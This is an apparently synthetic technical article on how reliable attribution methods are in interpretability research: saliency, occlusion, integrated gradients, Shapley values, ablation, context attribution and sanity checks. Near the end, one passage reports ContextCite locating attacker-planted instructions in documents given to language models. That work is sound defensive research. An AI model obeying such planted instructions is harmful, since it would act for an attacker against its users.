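# How reliable saliency and occlusion attribution are in interpretability research

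## What saliency and occlusion scores measure

Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. In one large branch of it, called attribution, researchers try to work out which parts of the input, or which components inside the network, produced a single output. An attribution method gives each part a number, called its attribution score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over a photograph or as shading over the words of a text. For instance, a doctor who uses a network to read scans might check the heatmap to see which region of the scan led to a diagnosis.

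Most attribution methods are based on two simple procedures. A saliency map shows how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. Occlusion measures how far the output moves when a researcher covers or deletes a part. Both took their familiar form in 2013, in work on image classifiers, and researchers have since applied them to language models and their internal components. Researchers disagree about how much the scores prove. Because of how the scores are defined, a network can use a part that scores zero, and a part can score highly only because of the way someone removed it.

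### Scores for the parts of an input

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and computes one number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, such as "dog" or "fire engine". This number is the class's score, or logit. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Language models work the same way, except that the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model predicts which token comes next.

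An attribution method explains one number, and the result can depend on whether that number is a logit or a probability. The probability of "dog" goes up when the logit for "cat" goes down, even if the logit for "dog" has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit for this reason when they generated artificial images typical of a class. Below, $f(x)$ stands for whichever output the researcher has picked.

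The gradient of $f$ with respect to input $i$, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes and all other inputs stay where they are. Simonyan and colleagues arrived at it by way of a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. Their saliency map therefore gives each pixel the score

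$$\text{saliency}_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

and, in a colour image, keeps the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that drives training, produces the scores for all pixels at once. The idea had a forerunner: Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

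They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects, starting from the brightest pixels, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner reached 29.9%, but its system was trained on object locations, unlike theirs. So bright pixels tend to fall on the object, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the maps show what the network relies on. A network may also rely on the background, and a map that showed this correctly would do worse at locating objects.

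Taking the absolute value throws away the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A common variant keeps the sign and multiplies by the input:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the input's current value stays the same between there and zero, so it is exact when the function is linear.

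Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score means as well as how it looks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more capital when invested in $x_2$. If the investor has put 1,000 into $x_1$ and 10 into $x_2$, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so most of the capital comes from $x_1$. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the present input, and the product a global one because it describes the effect of a feature compared with a reference value.

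Occlusion changes part of the input and measures the effect on the output instead of estimating it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier recognised the object in a picture or only its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image affect the output.

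Zeiler and Fergus gave no formula. Ancona and colleagues wrote down the version that replaces one feature at a time with zero, and with a general replacement value $x'_i$ it reads

$$\text{occlusion}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

The replacement value, called the baseline, represents an absent input. In text, researchers delete a word or replace it with a neutral token, and they often call the method leave-one-out. The formula also applies to a group of inputs replaced together, and the size of the group affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues varied the size of the grey patch, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. Occlusion is slow because every part needs its own run of the network, and elaborate versions can take hours for one image.

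Two further methods come up constantly in arguments about the first three. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

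At $\alpha = 0$ the network receives the baseline, such as a black image, and at $\alpha = 1$ the real image. In practice a computer sums the gradient at 20 to 300 points in between. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a general framework for explaining predictions. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Then

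$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the model's output when input $i$ is added to a set of other inputs. The fraction is the probability that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random order. A Shapley value is the average change from adding an input, over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee fill in the absent inputs with an expected value given the known ones. The examples below use a fixed baseline, which is simpler. Shapley values are also complete, but the number of subsets doubles with every added input, so researchers have to estimate the values from samples when there are many inputs.

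All of these scores except the bare gradient compare the input with a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where two baselines give different results and neither is a mistake. Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 with the baseline $(0, 0)$. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input.

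### Scores for components inside a transformer

The same procedures work on the inside of a network. Current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token position in the text, known as the residual stream. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP layers take the stream as their input and add their outputs to it. In the account that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer $l$ is

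$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^l$ that of its MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the model runs and recording how the logits change. It is occlusion applied inside the model, and it also needs a replacement value. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a collection of texts. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on a different text, so that later layers receive something the component actually produces. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation to study factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", drawing the replacements from 15 other prompts. Individual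 replacements gave noisy results, so the scores were usable only as averages.

Activation patching is a similar method in which the researcher chooses the second text deliberately. Suppose two prompts differ only in the athlete's name, with a baseball player in one and a footballer in the other. The researcher saves a component's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model processes the other. If inserting the footballer's version into the baseball prompt pushes the answer towards football, the component carries information about the sport. Inserting the baseball version into the footballer's prompt tests whether that component alone is enough to produce the answer "baseball".

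Once a component has changed, the components after it receive a different input and may change as well. Whether to let them do so is a choice, and it separates two measures. Write $A$ for the component, $\tilde a$ for the replacement, and $M$ for all the other components, whose values in the intact run are $m(x)$. The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that the researcher has forced:

$$\text{total effect} = f(x) - f\big(x \mid do(A = \tilde a)\big)$$

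$$\text{direct effect} = f(x) - f\big(x \mid do(A = \tilde a,\; M = m(x))\big)$$

Here a positive number means the component raised the output. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because downstream components can change in response. The direct effect is only what the component itself adds to the logit, with the rest of the model held at its original values.

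Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "baseball", and a later MLP layer adds another 1 in response to the head. Replacing the head's output with zeros has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 3. If the MLP layer instead subtracts 1 in response, the direct effect is still 2 and the total effect falls to 1. A large gap between the two effects shows that later components reacted. Sometimes they make up for the loss, which is called self-repair.

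The direct effect is unusually easy to compute in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. McGrath and colleagues show that if the final rescaling factor stays fixed, a component's direct effect on a logit is the difference between its original and replacement outputs, rescaled and passed through the unembedding matrix. But only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token. A component at an earlier position can influence the prediction only through a later attention head, so its direct effect is zero even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

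### Two functions worked by hand

Two functions simple enough to work out by hand show how saliency and occlusion differ. Both functions take inputs $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0. The first is the plain sum, $a + b$. The second is a capped sum, $\min(1, a + b)$, which stops rising once it reaches 1.

For the plain sum $a + b$, with both inputs equal to 1, all the methods give $a$ the same score. The slope with respect to each input is 1 everywhere, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 1. Removing $a$ lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its occlusion score is also 1. The average slope along any path is 1, and $a$ adds 1 to the output whether it is added before or after $b$.

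The capped sum, $\min(1, a + b)$, works like a detector that gives its full output when either of two clues is present. Networks can build such functions easily. The ReLU, the most common unit in image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with zero, and $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ equals the capped sum for any inputs. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a network with this behaviour to argue that perturbation methods and gradient methods share a weakness. At $a = b = 1$ the uncapped total is 2, which is above the cap, so the function is flat and both gradients are 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0.

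| Method | $a + b$: score for each input | $\min(1, a+b)$: score for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 |
| Change when both inputs go | 2 in total | 1 in total |

Integrated gradients increases both inputs together from 0 to 1. The capped sum has slope 1 in each input until both reach 1/2, where the total hits the cap, and slope 0 after that, so the average slope is 1/2. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average contribution is also 1/2.

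An identity from Ancona and colleagues explains why occlusion agrees with the gradient here. An occlusion score is also an average slope multiplied by the input, taken along a path on which one input grows from zero while the others stay at their final values. For $a$ in the capped sum, this path runs from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, so it starts at the cap and stays in the flat region. Integrated gradients samples the function along a different path, which starts at $(0, 0)$ and has half its length on the slope.

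Gradients and occlusion still fail for different reasons. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a capped function with one input, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, at $x = 2$. The gradient is again 0 because the function is flat at that point, but removing $x$ takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the full score of 1. Occlusion gives 0 in the two-input case because the second input keeps the output unchanged when the first is removed.

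Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions for the capped sum, but they can differ for other functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline zero and $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, whereas the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients and also give this example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

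Whether the problem arises can also depend on which output is scored. If a researcher can score the total before the cap, every method gives each input a 1. Shrikumar and colleagues made this point in 2016 with a sigmoid, a smooth function that levels off at 1, applied to $x_1 + x_2$. Their method, DeepLIFT, divides the difference between the output and a reference output among the inputs. It gives $x_1 = 100$ a score of 0.5 when $x_2$ is 0, but only 0.25 when $x_2$ is also 100. Measured on the sum that enters the sigmoid, the score of $x_1$ is 100 in both cases. Softmax probabilities level off in much the same way, which is a second reason to prefer logits, though logits don't help when the levelling-off happens deep inside the network.

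That can easily happen in a transformer. Suppose two attention heads each write a 1 into the residual stream, and a later MLP layer adds them, caps the sum at 1, and passes the result to the logit. Zero-ablating one head has no total effect, because the other head keeps the MLP layer at its cap. It also has no direct effect if the heads reach the logit only through the MLP layer. Both measures are therefore zero for each head, even though ablating the two heads together removes their whole contribution.

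### When a low score is a miss

Whether the zeros in the table are wrong depends on the question being asked. The occlusion score of 0 correctly shows that the output would not change without $a$. But starting from the baseline, $a$ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and the function adds $a$ into its total whether or not $b$ is present. If that counts as contributing to the output, a score of 0 for $a$ is wrong.

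A false negative is a low score for a part that the model did use, according to a stated test of use. For the capped sum, a suitable test is whether adding the part to the baseline raises the output. Adding input $a$ does raise it, so the occlusion score of 0 for $a$ is a false negative by this test. Removing both inputs together shows that the pair matters, but not that $a$ does, because a pair with one useful input and one useless input could give the same result.

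A false positive is the opposite error, a high score for a part that the model did not use, again according to a stated test. The replacement value can cause one. A grey square over an empty patch of sky may lower the score for "aeroplane" because the square has hard edges and nothing like it appeared in training, even if the network did not use the sky. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every check that alters pixels has this problem, since the score may fall because the image has become unnatural. A score that is correct under one test can also be a false positive under another. The 1/2 that integrated gradients gives $a$ is a false positive if the test is whether removing $a$ changes the output, because removing it does not.

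Real classifiers raise the same ambiguity. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, note that the literature has no clear consensus on what saliency should be. They searched for the order of deletion that keeps an image in its class for as long as possible, and separately for the order that destroys the classification fastest. The features that survived longest in the first search were often not the first to go in the second, as one would expect them to be. In some images, almost any of several features was enough to preserve the class, so there was no definite choice of which to keep. The capped sum has the same structure, because either input alone is enough to keep the output and so both must be removed to destroy it.

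## The case for judging importance by output change

Saying that part of an input is important to a decision is a causal claim, and the direct way to test a causal claim is to intervene, as occlusion does. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. They reason that if a passage led the model to its answer, removing the passage should make that answer much less likely.

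A removal test looks for text that caused a model's statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution. An ordinary citation points to text that supports the statement, which they call corroborative attribution. Suppose a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer. A search for supporting text finds nothing, but removing the misread sentence changes the answer. If the model instead answered from what it learned in training, removing any passage should have little effect. Someone who is debugging the model or deciding whether to trust it often wants to know what it would have done without a given passage.

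Removing parts of the input also lets researchers make claims that can be proved wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on appealing pictures and too little on hypotheses with a stated null outcome. They give the example of a viewer who sees a heatmap highlighting a cat's ears and concludes that ears matter most to the network. The heatmap alone can't test that conclusion, but it becomes testable when someone predicts that covering the ears will lower the "cat" logit more than covering patches of the same size elsewhere. The hypothesis fails if covering the other patches lowers the logit just as much.

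Leavitt and Morcos use saliency maps as a case study in misleading intuition, partly because some maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights. They also cite one user study in which maps did not help people predict a network's answers and another in which maps helped only weakly. But they accept that a method can be useful for generating hypotheses that other experiments then test. Their argument therefore supports checking a heatmap by intervention more than relying on any particular heatmap.

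For language models, attention was the main alternative to saliency and occlusion. An attention head weights each position in the text, and the weight sets how much information the head takes from that position. Every run produces these weights without extra computation, one per token, so many researchers read them as importance scores. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that attention is the wrong tool for a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, and by then each position may already hold information from other words. Gradients and occlusion cover the whole path from the input words to the output. Bastings and Filippova also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably relied on. A gradient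 needs only one extra backward pass, so saving computation isn't a good reason to prefer attention.

Later results from Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit this view. When they ranked sentences by attention weight and removed the top ones, the ranking did nearly as well as their own method on the model Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any single alternative, though, and concede that a list of word scores explains a decision only in a very narrow sense.

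### When a single removal is enough

Removing one part of the input shows how the output changes without it. This change measures the part's contribution more generally only if the part does not interact with other parts in affecting the measured output, the model handles the altered input normally, and the output measure is not at a ceiling.

Interaction has an exact definition. Write $x_{-i}$ for the input with part $i$ removed and $x_{-ij}$ for the input with both $i$ and $j$ removed. The interaction between the two parts is

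$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-j}) + f(x_{-ij})$$

If the interaction between two parts is zero, removing both changes the output by the sum of the two separate changes. For the plain sum $a + b$ at $a = b = 1$, the interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. For the capped sum it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and single removals give both inputs too little credit. For the product $ab$ it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and single removals give too much credit. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two occlusion scores add up to 2, although the inputs together produced an output of only 1. When a part has no interactions, removing it has the same effect whatever else is present, so its occlusion score equals its Shapley value.

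In real contexts, the effects of removing different sentences can come close to adding up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave an answer about the weather in Antarctica based on a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

The output may fall simply because the model does not handle the altered input normally, as with the grey square over the sky. Bastings and Filippova give the same warning for text. The experiments on hand-built networks described below include one such error whose exact cause is known.

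A ceiling on the output measure can hide a large effect. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 without two passages, and each passage adds 4 to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With both passages present, the log-odds are 8 and the probability is 0.9997. Removing one passage lowers the probability by less than 0.02, to 0.982, while removing both lowers it by about 0.5. Measured in log-odds, the drops are 4 and 8. Log-probability, a common choice for language models, has the same problem as probability because it has a ceiling at 0. Removing one passage lowers it by only 0.018.

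Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because probabilities are bounded. Using log-odds removes the interaction in the example because the passages' effects add up before the ceiling applies. Like logits, log-odds do not help with a ceiling inside the network.

### Two networks that solve the same task

An attribution is hard to check when nobody knows how the network works. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of several small LSTMs by hand. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory, the cell state, from each step to the next. In the main task, the network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and decides whether it contains ab, bc, cd or dc. The two letters must appear in that order, but other letters may come between them, so "acb" counts as containing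 ab. Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly in different ways.

The first network uses four counters to record how often each letter has appeared, and three more to record how many b's, c's and d's have completed a pair with an earlier letter. After "aaabbc" the counters are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, each multiplied by a scaling constant. The network passes each of the last three counters through a function that levels off, then adds the results to get the score for "true".

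The second network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads. The network stores only the automaton's current state and the latest letter, and it clears its cell state at every step. At the end, it checks whether the automaton is in an accepting state.

Hao tested occlusion, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs by passing it back one layer at a time. In each of 100 random strings that contained a pair, he deleted the letter with the highest attribution score, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string he had to delete, so lower is better.

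| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the automaton network, occlusion clearly beats the gradient methods, which do about as well as deleting letters at random. On the counting network, integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result and occlusion does much worse.

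Occlusion does worse on the counting network because of redundancy. In "aacb", either "a" can pair with the "b". Blanking one "a" leaves the other, so occlusion scores both as 0. Integrated gradients probably gives both some credit, as it did for both inputs of the capped sum.

On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient times input and LRP give a nonzero score only to the last letter of the string. This is probably because an automaton jumps between separate states, and a tiny change to an early letter does not move it into a different one. The gradient for that letter is therefore practically zero, even though replacing the letter could change the answer.

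Occlusion makes a change large enough to matter, but it can give irrelevant letters high scores. Hao occludes a letter by feeding the network a vector of zeros, which sets the network's memory to zero, as if a new string were starting. The occlusion score therefore depends on whether the network would classify the letters after the blank as "true" by themselves. In "acb", blanking the c leaves only "b", so the answer changes to "false" and the c gets a high score. But the c is irrelevant, because deleting it would leave "ab", which still contains a pair. Occlusion does well in the deletion test despite this, because it also gives high scores to letters whose deletion breaks a pair.

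Two networks that give the same answer to every string can get very different heatmaps because all of these methods use inputs that aren't strings. Occlusion uses blanks, integrated gradients uses fractions of letters, and gradients use tiny changes to letters. The networks need not agree on these inputs, so the result there depends on the mechanism. If occlusion deleted letters instead of blanking them, it would use only real strings, and both networks would change their answer after exactly the same deletions.

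If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than $\delta$, their occlusion scores cannot differ by more than $2\delta$, since each score is the difference of two outputs, but their gradients can differ by any amount. Hao built versions of the counting network that differed only in a constant that set how strongly each letter moved the counters. In three of them, this constant differed by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps, and gradient times input produced a heatmap of zeros for all three.

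In a third task, Hao's network predicts the next closing bracket in a sequence by keeping the open brackets in a stack. All three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero, occlusion missed the matching bracket in some sequences, and LRP found it. He concludes that researchers should be sceptical of heatmaps, and that all five methods, including occlusion, failed on the automaton network. The networks are tiny and their weights are extreme, so the failure rates may not carry over to trained models. But someone studying a trained model usually doesn't know its mechanism, so they can't tell in advance which method suits it.

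### Removing passages from a language model's context

Leave-one-out attribution applies occlusion to the passages in a language model's context. Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the context, $R$ the response that the model gave, and $s_i$ one passage, such as a sentence or paragraph. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the score is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

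The score measures how much less likely the original response becomes, but not what the model would answer instead. To find that out, a user has to remove the passage and generate a new response.

The main difficulty is cost, because each passage needs its own run on top of the one with the full context. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count 166 sentences per article on average and 872 in the longest. Their method, ContextCite, needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once. It works as follows:

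1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the log-odds of the original response.
3. Repeat this a few dozen times or more, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero, which suits the problem because only a few sentences usually matter to a given statement. For the answer about Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, compared with the 99 runs leave-one-out would have taken.

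ContextCite's scores differ slightly in meaning from leave-one-out scores. Each run omits half of the sentences on average, so a sentence's weight reflects its effect across many reduced contexts, not only in the full one. For the capped sum, the four possible subsets of inputs give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. A linear fit without the LASSO penalty gives each input a weight of 1/2, while leave-one-out gives each a score of 0.

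Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three datasets and two models. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Both tests define importance as output change, so they can show which method best predicts the effects of removal, but not whether removal is the right standard.

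ContextCite was also useful for finding hidden instructions that an attacker had planted in a document. It ranked the planted text as the most influential passage in more than 95% of cases, although some of the test sets had only about twenty examples each. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest, not to the planted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had assumed that the planted text caused the refusal, but the model still refused after they removed it.

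AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and makes it cheaper to approximate. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Removing a passage does not affect the model's calculations for the text before it, so the computer can reuse them. This halves the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Scoring in stages.** The method first removes whole paragraphs, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from those. Across paragraphs in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the score of a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
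- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates how likely the large model's response is with and without each passage. For Llama with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter version 0.88.

The small model can also pick out candidate passages for the large model to score. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the passages with unusually high scores in the large model. Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so attributing a response takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

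The drawback is that some of these scores no longer come from an intervention on the model in question. A small model's scores show what the small model would do without a passage, and the correlation is only evidence that the large model would behave similarly. Scoring in stages depends on paragraphs interacting little. If two paragraphs repeat the same fact, both can score low and drop out at the first stage. Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT mainly by how well it recovers the exact leave-one-out scores, so reproducing an error in those scores counts as correct.

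Neither method guarantees how close its estimates are to the true leave-one-out values. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that does, under an assumption about the model. They replace deletion with a dial $w_i$ for each of the $n$ tokens. At 0 the token is fully present, and at 1 no attention head can take anything from it, which is equivalent to deleting it while the other tokens keep their positions. Let $\phi(w)$ be the output, for example the log-probability of the response, and let $e_i$ be the setting that turns off only token $i$. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives

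$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(0) + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \dots$$

where $T^{(r)}$ collects the derivatives of order $r$, divided by $r!$. One backward pass gives the first two terms for all tokens. The remaining terms correct for curvature, but computing all of $T^{(2)}$ would mean finding $n^2$ numbers, and the higher orders are larger still.

The algorithm estimates the terms it needs from random directions. It draws a vector $g$ of independent random complex numbers with mean 0 and average squared size 1. It differentiates the gradient along $g$ to get $\sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij} g_j$ for every token $i$ at once, then multiplies each result by the complex conjugate $\overline{g_i}$. Over many draws, $g_j\overline{g_i}$ averages 0 when $j \neq i$ and 1 when $j = i$, so only $T^{(2)}_{ii}$ remains. It estimates higher-order terms similarly. The algorithm discards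 the most extreme estimates before averaging, and it runs the model directly for the tokens whose estimates look noisiest.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. The proof uses the bound $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \alpha / 4^r$, where the left side is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and $\alpha$ is a constant. If it holds, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every one of the $n$ estimates is within $\varepsilon\alpha$ of the true value. The number of model evaluations is at most of the order of

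$$\min\left\{n,\; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

For a fixed accuracy and confidence, this number stops growing once the prompt is long enough. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed confidence, no algorithm limited to the same kind of evaluation can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The formula omits large constants. With the values chosen in the proof, $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and 99% confidence require about 19,500 evaluations, so the guarantee saves work only on prompts with more than about 19,500 tokens. Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes the higher derivatives. The algorithm may need far fewer evaluations in practice, since proofs often use generous constants.

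There is still little evidence from real models. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question about a heat-sensitive coating. They scored that passage by removing it directly and estimated scores for the other eleven, using eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the terms fell over the first four orders, as the stability assumption requires, but this does not show that the assumption holds for longer prompts or larger models. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that with twelve passages it may be faster to remove each one and run the model again.

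## The case for distrusting untested attribution methods

An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, has no access to any classifier, yet its output can look very much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the two to show how little anyone learns about an attribution method by looking at its maps. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a bird by its shape will take the bird's outline as confirmation, whatever produced it. Researchers persuaded by this argument trust a method only after it has passed a test it could have failed.

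Mathematical axioms are no substitute for such tests, because a useless method can satisfy them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, repeat an example from Montavon in which a method gives every pixel the same score. This method satisfies several proposed axioms because its scores can add up to the output and two networks with the same outputs always get the same map.

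### Two sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. In each, the researcher destroys something a good explanation should depend on, then sees whether the saliency map changes.

In the first check, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputes the map after each step until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. If the map stays the same throughout, it can't help anyone debug the network, because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

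The second check breaks the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels. The researcher then trains a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If an attribution method produced the same explanations for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations would not show how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

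Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels
- the same correlation after taking absolute values, so that only the size of each score counts
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients, which record the edges in each map and their directions

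The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both checks. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, then adds them up into a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the input, which gives cleaner pictures. It failed, because its map on Inception v3 hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. Training the model on shuffled labels did change the guided backpropagation map, but the map still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

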